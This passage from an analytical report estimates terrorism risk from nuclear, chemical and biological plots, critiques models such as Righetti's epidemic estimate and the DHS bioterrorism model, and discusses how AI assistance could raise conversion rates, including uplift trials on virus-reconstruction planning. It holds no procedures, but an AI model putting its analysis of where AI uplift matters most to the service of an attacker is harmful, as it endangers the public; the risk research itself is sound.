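Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the yearly probability run from one in three billion to more than one in two. This range mixes units, since the lower figure is Mueller's probability per attempt and the higher one comes from a 2004 book by the political scientist Graham Allison, which Bunn cites as a source for ten-year probabilities. Converting both to yearly rates would still leave them more than eight orders of magnitude apart.

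Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that the available data are too far removed from the event for any analyst to give it a meaningful probability. They would use models to find out where experts disagree rather than rely on the totals. This is good advice for researchers, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on guarding nuclear material, and the budget it can justify depends heavily on the probability it uses. Bunn values the damage from one attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance over ten years has an expected cost of $40 billion. With six attempts a decade and Mueller's one-in-a-million chance per attempt, the expected cost is about $23 million.

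### Borrowing rates from comparable events

Righetti's model of a deliberate epidemic also multiplies several judgements together, but he compares most of them with data from other fields. He estimates how many people have the education and money to try, what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, and what share of those could manage the practical side without being stopped. The remaining parameters are the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people, and the number of deaths if it does.

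The first four parameters differ by training. The table gives his central estimates with 90 per cent credible intervals. The last row is the product of the central estimates in each column.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
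| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The three groups together would carry out 0.0077 attacks a year. Righetti gives each attack a 20 per cent chance (10 to 40 per cent) of causing an epidemic, so his baseline risk is 0.15 per cent a year. The PhDs are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the risk.

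The number of people is the best-supported of these inputs. Righetti starts with American degree statistics, estimates how many graduates could afford the equipment, and extrapolates the result to the whole world.

Laboratory success is much less certain, because he found no published trial of how well non-experts do this kind of work. In an earlier study, 12 experts put the chance at 0 to 5 per cent for novices and 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled people. He also draws on a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The survey asked about success after a given number of months, so he had to estimate how long people would keep trying. He assumes that 32 per cent of those who put in one month will reach three months, 16 per cent will reach six and 8 per cent will reach a year. The median answers for graduates were 0.8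 per cent success after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. Combining the two gives

0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% = about 1%

The 0.16 is the share who give up between three and six months, and the first 0.08 is the share who give up between six months and a year. More than half of the total comes from the 8 per cent who persist for at least a year, so the estimate is sensitive to the size of that group.

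As what he calls a sanity check, Righetti looks at error rates in other technical work. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and the chance of a mistake at each is 3 per cent, a rate reported for surgery, the chance of completing it is 65 per cent. Mueller uses the same method, but with a 50 per cent chance of success at each step instead of 97. Similar comparisons for graduates suggest a success rate of only 0.02 per cent, one fiftieth of the value in the model. These estimates are too far apart to be much more than a rough check.

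The comparisons for operational success vary just as widely. Individuals who tried to get a CBRN weapon succeeded in 26 per cent of recorded cases. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target (6 per cent), while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded (78 per cent). An analyst's choice of reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a probability) can therefore change the answer by a factor of 12. Righetti estimates about 20 per cent for novices in general, but uses a higher figure for those who succeed in the laboratory because they are probably more capable than average.

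It is unclear how far he raises it, because he gives the value for graduates as 50 per cent in his text, 26 per cent in his detailed table and 33 per cent in his summary table. The summary table also mislabels the row of success rates as the share of people "caught or stopped". The differences matter little, because using 50 per cent for everyone without a PhD would raise the baseline only from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent.

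Righetti estimates the chance that a release causes an epidemic by multiplying three probabilities. He puts the chance that any known virus design could cause one at 40 per cent, that the attacker picks such a design at 50 per cent, and that it then spreads at 80 per cent. The product is 16 per cent, which he rounds up to 20. He relies mainly on private conversations with experts, so readers can't check the evidence. The survey was little help because the answers fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

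Based on natural epidemics, the model assumes that an epidemic would kill an average of 2.5 million people. Multiplying this by 0.15 per cent gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000, which is the median of his simulations. Expected deaths are by definition a mean, and a small number of simulations with enormous death tolls raise the mean well above the median, so 2,000 is too low.

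Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with a median of 0.1 per cent a year (0.01 to 1 per cent). Their agreement is reassuring about the individual inputs, but it is not independent confirmation because they had seen its reasoning.

### Checking the estimate of intent

Intent is the least certain parameter in the model. For PhDs, its interval spans a factor of 100, while the intervals for the number of people and for laboratory success each span a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, intent accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in the estimated rate of epidemics started by PhDs.

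Righetti judges that about two science or engineering graduates in 30 years would have tried to start an epidemic if they could. He divides these two cases by 200 million person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year, and gets 0.01 per million person-years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, which gives 0.0033 per million, a third of his figure. There were fewer graduates in the 1990s, so 600 million is somewhat too high, but the number of graduates would have to average below 7 million over the 30 years to justify 200 million.

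The correction changes the final result by less than a factor of three, because Righetti also uses other comparisons. He supposes that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common as publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. His final value for graduates, 0.03, is close to the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0033 lowers that mean to 0.018. If the rates for all three groups fell in proportion, the baseline would drop from 0.15 to about 0.09 per cent a year.

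The assassination rate also has a puzzling denominator, 400 million person-years. The 32 plots cover the whole period since the Second World War, but 200 million people accumulate that many person-years in two years. The figure makes sense if it covers a small part of the population, such as science graduates. For all Americans, the rate would be about 0.002 plots per million person-years.

Intent may still be as common as Righetti thinks. He deliberately allows for plots missing from the public record, and the ricin cases suggest there could be many such plots. But readers could judge that allowance more easily if it were a separate factor in the model.

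The final interval may also be too narrow. The range for attacks by PhDs alone is 0.02 to 6 per cent a year, a factor of 300, while the range for all three groups together is 0.1 to 8 per cent, a factor of 80. The range probably shrinks because the simulation draws each group's values independently, so high draws for one group offset low draws for another. But an analyst who has misjudged how rare this intent is among PhDs has probably erred in the same direction for the other two groups, and those errors would not offset each other.

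### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Another approach does without stages altogether. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, ask how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 was, given the death tolls of other attacks. Their data cover 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the death tolls roughly follow a power law:

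share that killed at least x people = (x / 10)^(−1.4)

Under this formula, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about one twenty-fifth as common as those that kill at least ten. The same ratio applies to each further tenfold increase in deaths.

Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, from the data. This left a coordinated truck bombing in Iraq in 2007, which killed about 500 people, as the largest attack. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample, and averaged the resulting probabilities of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths. When the curve was a power law, the average probability was 0.000027 per deadly attack. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives an expected 0.36 attacks of at least that size, or a 30 per cent chance of at least one.

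They repeated the calculation with other curves.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with a starting point chosen for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not establish which curve was best, because the curves fit the observed attacks about equally well and differ mainly for attacks larger than any observed. Clauset and Woodard also tested the method on artificial data with a known answer, and its estimates were off by only a few per cent with 100 or more events. This shows that the method works when the true curve is a power law, but not that the sizes of terrorist attacks follow one.

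The estimate becomes more speculative as the threshold rises. Extending the power law to 10,000 deaths, 20 times the highest death toll in the data used to fit it, gives about 0.15 per cent a year. This is the same as Righetti's baseline, but the match is a coincidence, because the power law covers every kind of attacker and weapon in the data, whereas Righetti considers only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups.

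The method assumes that attacks are independent and that the process behind them stays the same. Clauset and Woodard doubt that this holds in the long run. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people hardly changed, which is some evidence that the shape of the curve is more stable than the number of attacks.

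The more important assumption for an untried weapon is that very large attacks come about in the same way as small ones. This is reasonable for bombs, since a group that can build a small one can often build a bigger one or several at once. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, the total probability rose to 56 per cent. Explosives contributed most, followed by fire and firearms, so their estimate mainly describes conventional attacks.

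There is no comparable series of small nuclear attacks from which to extrapolate. Deaths from a contagious biological weapon depend more on how the disease spreads than on the size of the initial release. A curve fitted to bombings contains no information about whether a group could acquire or produce either weapon, so it can't replace the conversion rates for those stages.

A severity curve is more useful once an analyst assumes that the attack has succeeded. Righetti uses records of natural epidemics this way, but the average number of deaths still depends mostly on the rarest events. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

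### Past forecasts and what happened

In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Richard Lugar published experts' forecasts of the risk of attack over the following five and ten years. Eighty-five people took part, according to the press release reproduced in ircworld's *Lugar Report on WMD Threats and Responses* (2005). They put the ten-year risk at 29 per cent for a nuclear attack, 40 per cent for a dirty bomb, and more than 30 per cent each for a major chemical and a major biological attack.

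No nuclear, dirty-bomb or major biological attack took place in those ten years. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, Syria, in 2013, but most governments that investigated blamed the Syrian state, so it counts toward the chemical forecast only if the question included attacks by states.

If the other three risks were independent, the experts' figures implied at most a 30 per cent chance that none of them would happen. A sceptic who gave each risk a 5 per cent chance would have put that figure at 86 per cent. None of them happened, which favours the sceptic by about three to one. This is only modest evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, and it is weaker still if they thought the risks were positively correlated.

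The average answer may not have been typical either. The Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) gives a median estimate of 10 per cent for a nuclear attack within five years. At a constant rate, the average of 29 per cent over ten years is equivalent to about 16 per cent over five. A minority of very high answers may have pulled up the average, but it is also possible that some experts expected the risk to grow.

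Later accounts sometimes misreported the survey. A literature review by Johns Hopkins APL (2024) lists a news item whose headline put the chance of nuclear terrorism in the next decade at 70 per cent, more than twice the survey's figure. The headline probably used the combined risk of all four kinds of attack.

Bunn's example happens to give the same 29 per cent over ten years. Two decades have passed without a nuclear terrorist attack, which is long enough to test some forecasts from that period. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, discussed a forecast of 20 per cent a year and suggested the true figure was about a tenth of that. The table shows how likely 20 years without an attack would be if each yearly probability were correct and constant.

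| Forecast | Yearly probability | Chance of no attack in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast that Arms Control Wonk criticised | 20% | 1% |
| 50 per cent in ten years, the top of the range Bunn cites | 6.7% | 25% |
| Bunn's main example | 3.4% | 50% |
| Arms Control Wonk's own guess | 2% | 67% |
| Bunn's example with two factors halved | 0.8% | 85% |
| Mueller's one in a million per attempt | Less than 0.0001% | Almost 100% |

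The record is strong evidence against 20 per cent a year, but it favours Mueller over Bunn by only two to one, even though their estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Some high estimates have persisted since the early forecasts. An article from NDU Press (2018) says the investor Warren Buffett came to see nuclear terrorism as virtually inevitable and stopped his companies from insuring against it. It illustrates the argument with a risk of 10 per cent a year, which would make an attack almost certain within 50 years. If that rate had applied since 2006, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been only 12 per cent.

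Forecasts based on severity curves are no easier to test. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard gave a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another terrorist attack with at least 2,749 deaths, if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. No such attack occurred. The probability of that outcome was 81 per cent under the log-normal curve and 54 per cent under the power law, so ten years of new data favoured the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5.

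Nuclear forecasts will take even longer to tell apart. About 96 years would have to pass without an attack before the evidence favoured a risk of 0.34 per cent a year over one of 3.4 per cent by 20 to one.

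## Whether past conversion rates apply to future attackers

A century without an attack could help settle the dispute over nuclear terrorism only if the yearly risk stayed constant. Analysts make a similar assumption when they apply a conversion rate from past plots to new ones. Critics object that attackers, unlike machines, decide what to do, so the rate may change.

### Why an attacker is not like a valve

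The objection has four steps:

1. A valve fails for physical reasons. It does not choose when to fail, and an estimate of its failure rate has no effect on it.
2. An attacker chooses a weapon, a target and a time after considering the defences.
3. A recorded conversion rate therefore partly reflects choices that past attackers made, with the information they had and against the defences of the time.
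4. Attackers, defences and the available tools (AI systems among them) all change, so the old rate may be wrong for future attackers.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives several examples of how this can happen. In one, an attacker waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose the chance each month is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An attacker who waits for at least 50 per cent will strike about six times a year and succeed 75 per cent of the time. One who waits for at least 90 per cent will strike about 1.2 times a year and succeed 95 per cent of the time. Although both have the same skill and face the same defences, the more patient attacker has a higher conversion rate and carries out only about a quarter as many successful attacks.

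Information has a similar effect. In another of their examples, an attacker can try only one of two plans, a harder one with a 30 per cent chance of success and an easier one with a 60 per cent chance. The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan would work, and drops it if it would not. The last two columns of the table follow from their assumptions.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of an attack | Share of attacks that succeed | Chance of a successful attack |
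|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Whether the easier plan would work | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether each plan would work | 72% | 100% | 72% |

A successful attack is more likely in the last case than when the attacker knows nothing, although Brown and Cox describe the last case as having the lowest risk because the attacker sometimes decides not to attack. An analyst who saw attempts fall by 28 per cent and kept the old conversion rate would estimate the chance of a successful attack at 43 per cent, when it had risen to 72 per cent.

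Brown and Cox also consider attackers who read the defender's estimates. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker responds by picking the one in the middle, that choice makes the ranking wrong. This is a serious problem for a published list of vulnerable targets, but much less of one for an estimate of how many attacks happen worldwide, which few plotters would have reason to consult.

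### The 2008 review of the bioterrorism model

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a model of bioterrorism risk that used event trees, a method from nuclear safety. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the model in 2008 and advised against using it for decisions until DHS corrected it.

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes a 17-stage model covering 28 biological agents. The stages run from how often a group starts an attack, through its choice of target and agent, to several chances to stop the attack. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions. The reviewers thought the chance of a terrorist making a particular choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". For example, if scientists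 discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had believed, the model would predict more deaths from it, but the chance of terrorists choosing it would stay the same.

The model also assumed that groups start attacks at a constant average rate. The reviewers expected any detected attack, even one that was stopped, to change so much that analysts would have to re-estimate the probabilities from scratch. If they are right, each plot added to the record of precursors makes the rest of that record less relevant.

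Some of the model's faults were unrelated to adaptive attackers. If a group that has carried out one attack has a 90 per cent chance of evading interdiction each time it tries another, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten attacks. The model's formula gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. Outsiders could not check the results because DHS had divided all its risk figures by an undisclosed constant.

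DHS responded that many of the key recommendations repeated those of an interim report, and that some of the criticism went well beyond a review of methods. The documents DHS attached included Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt's poll of risk analysts and a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies disputing a key recommendation.

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues defended the method in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. On this view, an analyst can assign probabilities to a terrorist's choice of weapon, just as they can to whether a pump will fail.

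Brown and Cox wrote their critique in response to that article. Ezell then objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

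Ezell and colleagues seem to be right about probability in general, and Brown and Cox's example of the two plans supports them. A defender who knows that the attacker can test the easier plan can still calculate a 60 per cent chance that the attacker will choose it and a 40 per cent chance that the attacker will choose the other. Brown and Cox use these figures to show that light protection against both plans would save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against the easier plan alone. The probabilities are useful here because the analyst has modelled what the attacker can learn.

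Brown and Cox make the stronger argument about records of past events. They cite an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises, in which simple models that relied on recent values came close to the target of 80 per cent accuracy. But a model that used only recent values would miss every start and end of a conflict. A fixed conversion rate may likewise work well in most years and fail in the years when attackers change.

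### Switching from one weapon to another

The best direct evidence that plotters make such choices is Binder's finding that at least 12 of 32 abandoned CBRN plots led to a conventional one. In one case, a couple in Britain planned an attack with ricin in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. With so few cases, the 95 per cent credible interval for the share who switch runs from about 23 to 55 per cent. The 12 plots are only 2 per cent of all recorded events, and the count does not show whether defences caused the change of plan.

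Switching can make a successful defence counterproductive. Discouraging a CBRN plot raises the expected number of mass-casualty attacks if

share who switch × conventional conversion rate > CBRN conversion rate

Suppose that 5 per cent of CBRN plots and 20 per cent of conventional plots would cause mass casualties. A new control that discourages 40 CBRN plots then prevents two mass-casualty attacks. But if the plotters switch to conventional weapons in 12 of every 32 cases, their 15 new plots lead to three such attacks. This comparison leaves out how many people each attack would harm, and it rests on the assumption that plotters who meet a new obstacle behave like those who gave up for other reasons.

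Pooled conversion rates can also mislead a defender about which weapon is more dangerous. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented data on two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeed | Type B attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

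Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with type B, and type A looks four times as likely to succeed only because elite attackers usually choose it. If new defences pushed everyone into type B, applying the pooled rate would give a fall in successes from 615 to 230, whereas applying the separate rates for each kind of attacker would give a rise to 1,029.

Even the separate rates may not hold after the switch. The 91 per cent rate is based on only 11 attacks, which the elite attackers may have chosen because the circumstances were unusually favourable.

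### Waves of attacks and the wars behind them

START recorded 284 CBRN attacks in 35 years, an average of about eight a year. If attacks happened independently at a constant rate, a year with 21 or more would occur roughly once in 9,000 years. In 1998, a single group in China carried out at least 21. Each of the three other large surges also came mainly from one organisation: first Aum Shinrikyo, then al-Qaeda in Iraq, then its successor, Islamic State. In a smaller surge in 2010, nine of the year's 12 attacks took place in Afghanistan.

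At least 43 per cent of the attacks happened amid an insurgency. In Iraq, Afghanistan and Cambodia together, 77 of 96 events (80 per cent) progressed to an attack, compared with 207 of 497 (42 per cent) elsewhere. Poor reporting of failed plots in war zones probably explains some of this gap. But insurgents also have advantages that a cell in a peaceful city lacks, so an analyst should hesitate to apply either rate to the other setting. Binder adds that insurgents have shown very little interest in biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so their record is mainly evidence about chemical attacks.

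Islamic State's campaign shows how quickly conditions can change. Its surge of chemical attacks began in 2014, the year it seized Mosul, and ended in 2017, the year it lost the city. Lucey's master's thesis, *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (2021), compares the group with Aum on six factors, including funding, technical experts and the support of leaders. It concludes that a chemical weapons effort becomes more likely when a group gains more safe haven or can change its approach to technology.

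The timing in Mosul fits the conclusion about safe haven, but two groups are too few to separate the effects of six factors. Both groups also used chemical weapons, so the comparison includes no group that had a safe haven and failed. A stronger test would include groups that held territory and never pursued them.

The campaign also affected plots elsewhere, since Binder links the later surge in foiled and abandoned plots to the group's operations abroad. A delay like this can change the overall conversion rate even when the rate for each kind of plotter stays the same. Suppose insurgents carry out an attack in 80 per cent of cases and plotters abroad in 20 per cent. A year with 20 insurgent cases and five abroad has an overall rate of 68 per cent. If the numbers are reversed two years later, the overall rate falls to 32 per cent.

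### Groups that attack faster as they grow

Even one group's attempt rate may not stay constant. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 910 groups between 1968 and 2008 and found that the typical delay before a group's next attack falls roughly in proportion to the number of attacks so far:

delay after attack k ≈ delay after the first attack / k

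If the first delay is a year, the second is six months and the third is four months. Such a group would carry out four attacks in its first two years and seven in its third. An analyst who projected the average of the first two years would expect only two attacks in the third.

Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration mainly to recruitment. Attacks attract new members, who form more cells, and the cells work in parallel, each no faster than before. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the physicist Neil Johnson found a similar pattern but interpreted it as learning, as when factory workers get quicker with practice.

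Which rate to adjust depends on why groups speed up. If they are recruiting, the attempt rate grows but the conversion rates may stay the same. If they are learning, the conversion rates may rise as well.

Two findings suggest that recruitment, rather than learning, shortens the delay. The delay shrinks about as fast as growth in numbers alone would predict, whereas learning should make it shrink faster. Attacks by large or experienced groups were also no deadlier on average than those by small or new ones. The chance that a deadly attack becomes a very large one therefore seems fairly stable as a group develops, which is some evidence against the objection at that stage. But most of the attacks involved conventional weapons, and a record of attacks cannot show whether groups also became better at avoiding arrest or acquiring weapons.

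Part of the acceleration may be a selection effect. Only groups that reach a 20th attack contribute to the average delay at that point, and groups that always attacked often are more likely to reach it. The average would then fall even if no group sped up. But Clauset and Gleditsch report that no group in their sample progressively slowed down, so selection is probably not the whole explanation.

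Defenders adapt too. Johnson and his colleagues found that attacks with improvised bombs accelerated less than other kinds of attack, and that the rate of fatal attacks in Kabul and in Zabul province stayed steady. They took this as a sign that the military was adapting to the bombs and containing the escalation.

### Repairing the estimates

The simplest correction is to give recent years more weight. Suppose a record has ten years with 20 attempts each, followed by two years with five each. The plain average is 17.5 a year. If the analyst gives each year half the weight of the year after it, the estimate falls to 8.7, which is much closer to the current rate. However, the relative error due to chance rises from 7 to 16 per cent.

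That drawback is far greater for mass-casualty attacks. With the same weighting, even a very long record counts as only about two years of observation. By the rule of three, two years without an attack are compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 a year, which is too high to be a useful upper limit.

Separate conversion rates for different types of group help when the next attacker resembles earlier ones. For example, an analyst assessing an Islamist cell can start from 35 per cent, the share of Islamist events in START's data that reached an attack, then adjust for the country and the weapon.

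The conversion rate for a new type of attacker needs a much wider interval than the worldwide rate of 48 per cent, whose narrow interval describes only the average of the recorded plots. START's data include seven named motives with more than 20 events each. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the rates for those seven motives gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 98 per cent for an eighth motive. That is hardly better than knowing nothing, although some of the spread among the seven rates comes from small numbers of events and uneven reporting.

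Models of weapon choice calculate which weapon an attacker would prefer. In an invented example, a bomb has a 30 per cent chance of harming 20 people, an average of six, and a chemical weapon has a 5 per cent chance of harming 100, an average of five. An attacker who wants to harm as many people as possible picks the bomb. If better security halves the bomb's chance of success, its average falls to three and the attacker switches to chemicals. No one could have predicted the switch from a count of past chemical plots, because nothing about chemical weapons had changed.

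The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends several methods of this kind. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the result and chooses the most damaging option, and the defender then limits the damage. The reviewers also suggest exercises in which people play the terrorists, to find attacks the analysts have missed. They doubt that any one of their proposed models would be enough.

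These models are mostly meant to help a government choose defences. They would not give a yearly attack rate if the stage for how often terrorists attack were removed, as the reviewers recommended. The models also assume that the analyst knows what attackers want. Lucey cites research suggesting that most groups prefer familiar weapons and innovate only when necessary. If so, a model in which attackers always choose the most damaging weapon would overestimate how often they switch weapons.

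### Which uses survive the objection

Precursor counts remain good at detecting change. START has recorded no more than ten events in any year since 2017. If the 35-year average of 17 a year still applied, the chance of six such years in a row would be less than 1 in 10 million. Some recent plots will become public later, but it would take a great many to raise the counts to the old average. By contrast, six years without a mass-casualty attack would be unremarkable, because this would happen 42 per cent of the time at the earlier illustrative rate of 0.143 attacks a year.

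Comparisons between stages are also fairly reliable within one set of plots. In the American events, for example, most of the failed plots ended before the plotters obtained an agent. Failures missing from the data tend to be early ones, so adding them would probably strengthen that conclusion. The comparison is a less reliable guide to where a new defence would do the most good, because plotters may respond to the defence by changing weapons.

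The objection applies most strongly to estimates that use a single long-run rate. Suppose that mass-casualty attacks occur at a rate of 0.25 a year while a group like Aum or Islamic State is active and 0.04 a year otherwise, and that each condition holds half the time. The average rate is 0.145 a year, which implies a 52 per cent chance of at least one attack in the next five years. The chance is actually 71 per cent if such a group is active throughout and 18 per cent if none is. For setting a five-year budget, knowing which groups are active would be more useful than a more precise average.

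## How AI assistance changes particular conversion rates

A long-run average also leaves out the effect of any tool that past attackers did not have. AI systems that answer technical questions are one such tool, and several research groups have tried to measure how much they help. Uplift is the amount by which such a tool increases a person's or group's chance of completing a stage. If analysts know which stage a tool affects, they can change only that stage's conversion rate.

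### What uplift at one stage can do

Suppose a tool multiplies a conversion rate c by a factor u. The new rate is u × c, and since no rate can exceed 1,

u ≤ 1/c

If AI assistance multiplies the conversion rate at one stage by a factor u and nothing else changes, the attack rate also rises by a factor of u. Uplift at several stages multiplies, so a tool that triples one rate and doubles another produces six times as many attacks. Because a conversion rate can't exceed 100%, uplift is at most twofold at a stage that half of all plotters already pass, but could be a hundredfold at a stage that one in 100 passes.

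The next table applies the limit to the invented example from the beginning, with ten attempts and 0.03 attacks a year.

| Stage | Conversion rate | Largest possible uplift | Attacks per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.3 | 3.3 times | 0.1 |
| Use | 0.2 | 5 times | 0.15 |
| Mass casualties | 0.05 | 20 times | 0.6 |
| All three together | 0.003 | 333 times | 10 |

A conversion rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the most that AI assistance could multiply it by depends on how low the true rate is. In START's data, 28 of 132 biological plots reached an attack, so assistance could multiply that rate by at most 4.7. The true rate may be well below the recorded one. If only one failed plot in ten became public, the true rate would be about 3 per cent, and assistance could multiply it by at most 38.

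Tools rarely help everyone equally. If the people a tool helps account for a share w of attacks without it, and their chance of success rises by a factor u, the total number of attacks is multiplied by

1 + w × (u − 1)

A fivefold uplift for people who account for 30 per cent of attacks therefore raises the total only 2.2 times.

### Righetti's main scenario

Righetti uses his model of deliberate epidemics to estimate the effect of future AI systems that pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus in a laboratory within three months by ten percentage points. In the second, graduates using AI write an attack plan that judges score 7 out of 9. For comparison, he cites a 2023 study by Mouton and colleagues in which teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

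He assumes such systems would also help biology PhDs and people without a science degree. The table uses the values from his summary, some of which differ slightly from the detailed values used for the baseline.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
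| Attacks per year, before | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Attacks per year, after | 0.0121 | 0.0436 | 0.0132 |
| Increase | 2 times | 22 times | 20 times |

If an attack has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly risk rises from 0.17 to 1.4 per cent. The medians of Righetti's simulations are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. Replacing the 33 per cent for operational success with the 26 per cent in his detailed table lowers the 1.4 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which removes most of the difference from his median. Reading the summary's mislabelled row literally, as the share of people caught or stopped, would raise the 1.4 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

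In the simulations, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because PhDs account for 70 per cent of attacks before the change, and their rate doubles. The graduates' share of the risk grows from 23 to 63 per cent, so the most likely attacker is no longer a trained biologist.

Righetti assumes that intent doubles for graduates and others because more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the risk after the change would be 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4, so nearly half of the final figure depends on a guess about motivation that no laboratory trial could test.

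Operational success stays the same because Righetti assumes that two effects of AI roughly cancel out. The baseline rate already allows for the above-average ability of people who can make a virus without AI. AI would let less able people through the laboratory stage, which should lower the average success rate at the next stage, but it would also help with planning. If operational success instead fell to the 20 per cent he estimates for novices in general, the risk would be about 0.9 per cent.

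In a second scenario, AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the chance that an attack causes an epidemic from 20 to 30 per cent and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The median yearly risk rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, probably because his simulation draws the chance of an epidemic from the whole interval of 10 to 60 per cent, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 24 per cent. Expected deaths, which rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year in the first scenario, reach 52,000 in the second. This further increase comes far more from the higher death toll than from the higher conversion rate.

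When he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, and when he raised only their rate of intent to one per million, they stayed below 33,000. Raising both produced more than 100,000 expected deaths a year.

### What other forecasters expected

The 11 specialists and superforecasters who reviewed the analysis expected a smaller effect. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent in the main scenario, with a 90 per cent range of 0.1 to 3.3 per cent. Most of the difference from Righetti's result seems to come from the number of capable people, which the specialists thought would grow from 75,000 to 350,000, less than half the increase in his model.

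In their comments, three of them thought that raising the rate of intent was too speculative. A fourth wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor," but a fifth expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people did.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI systems gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

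That condition was plausible. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But the experts had to guess how a test score would translate into a conversion rate. Trials with human participants are a more direct way to estimate how AI assistance changes that rate.

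### Tests of planning and computer work

Written plans require the fewest resources to test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Ten had access to an early version of Beam and ten to Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. An expert checked each plan for 14 elements it would need in order to work in a laboratory.

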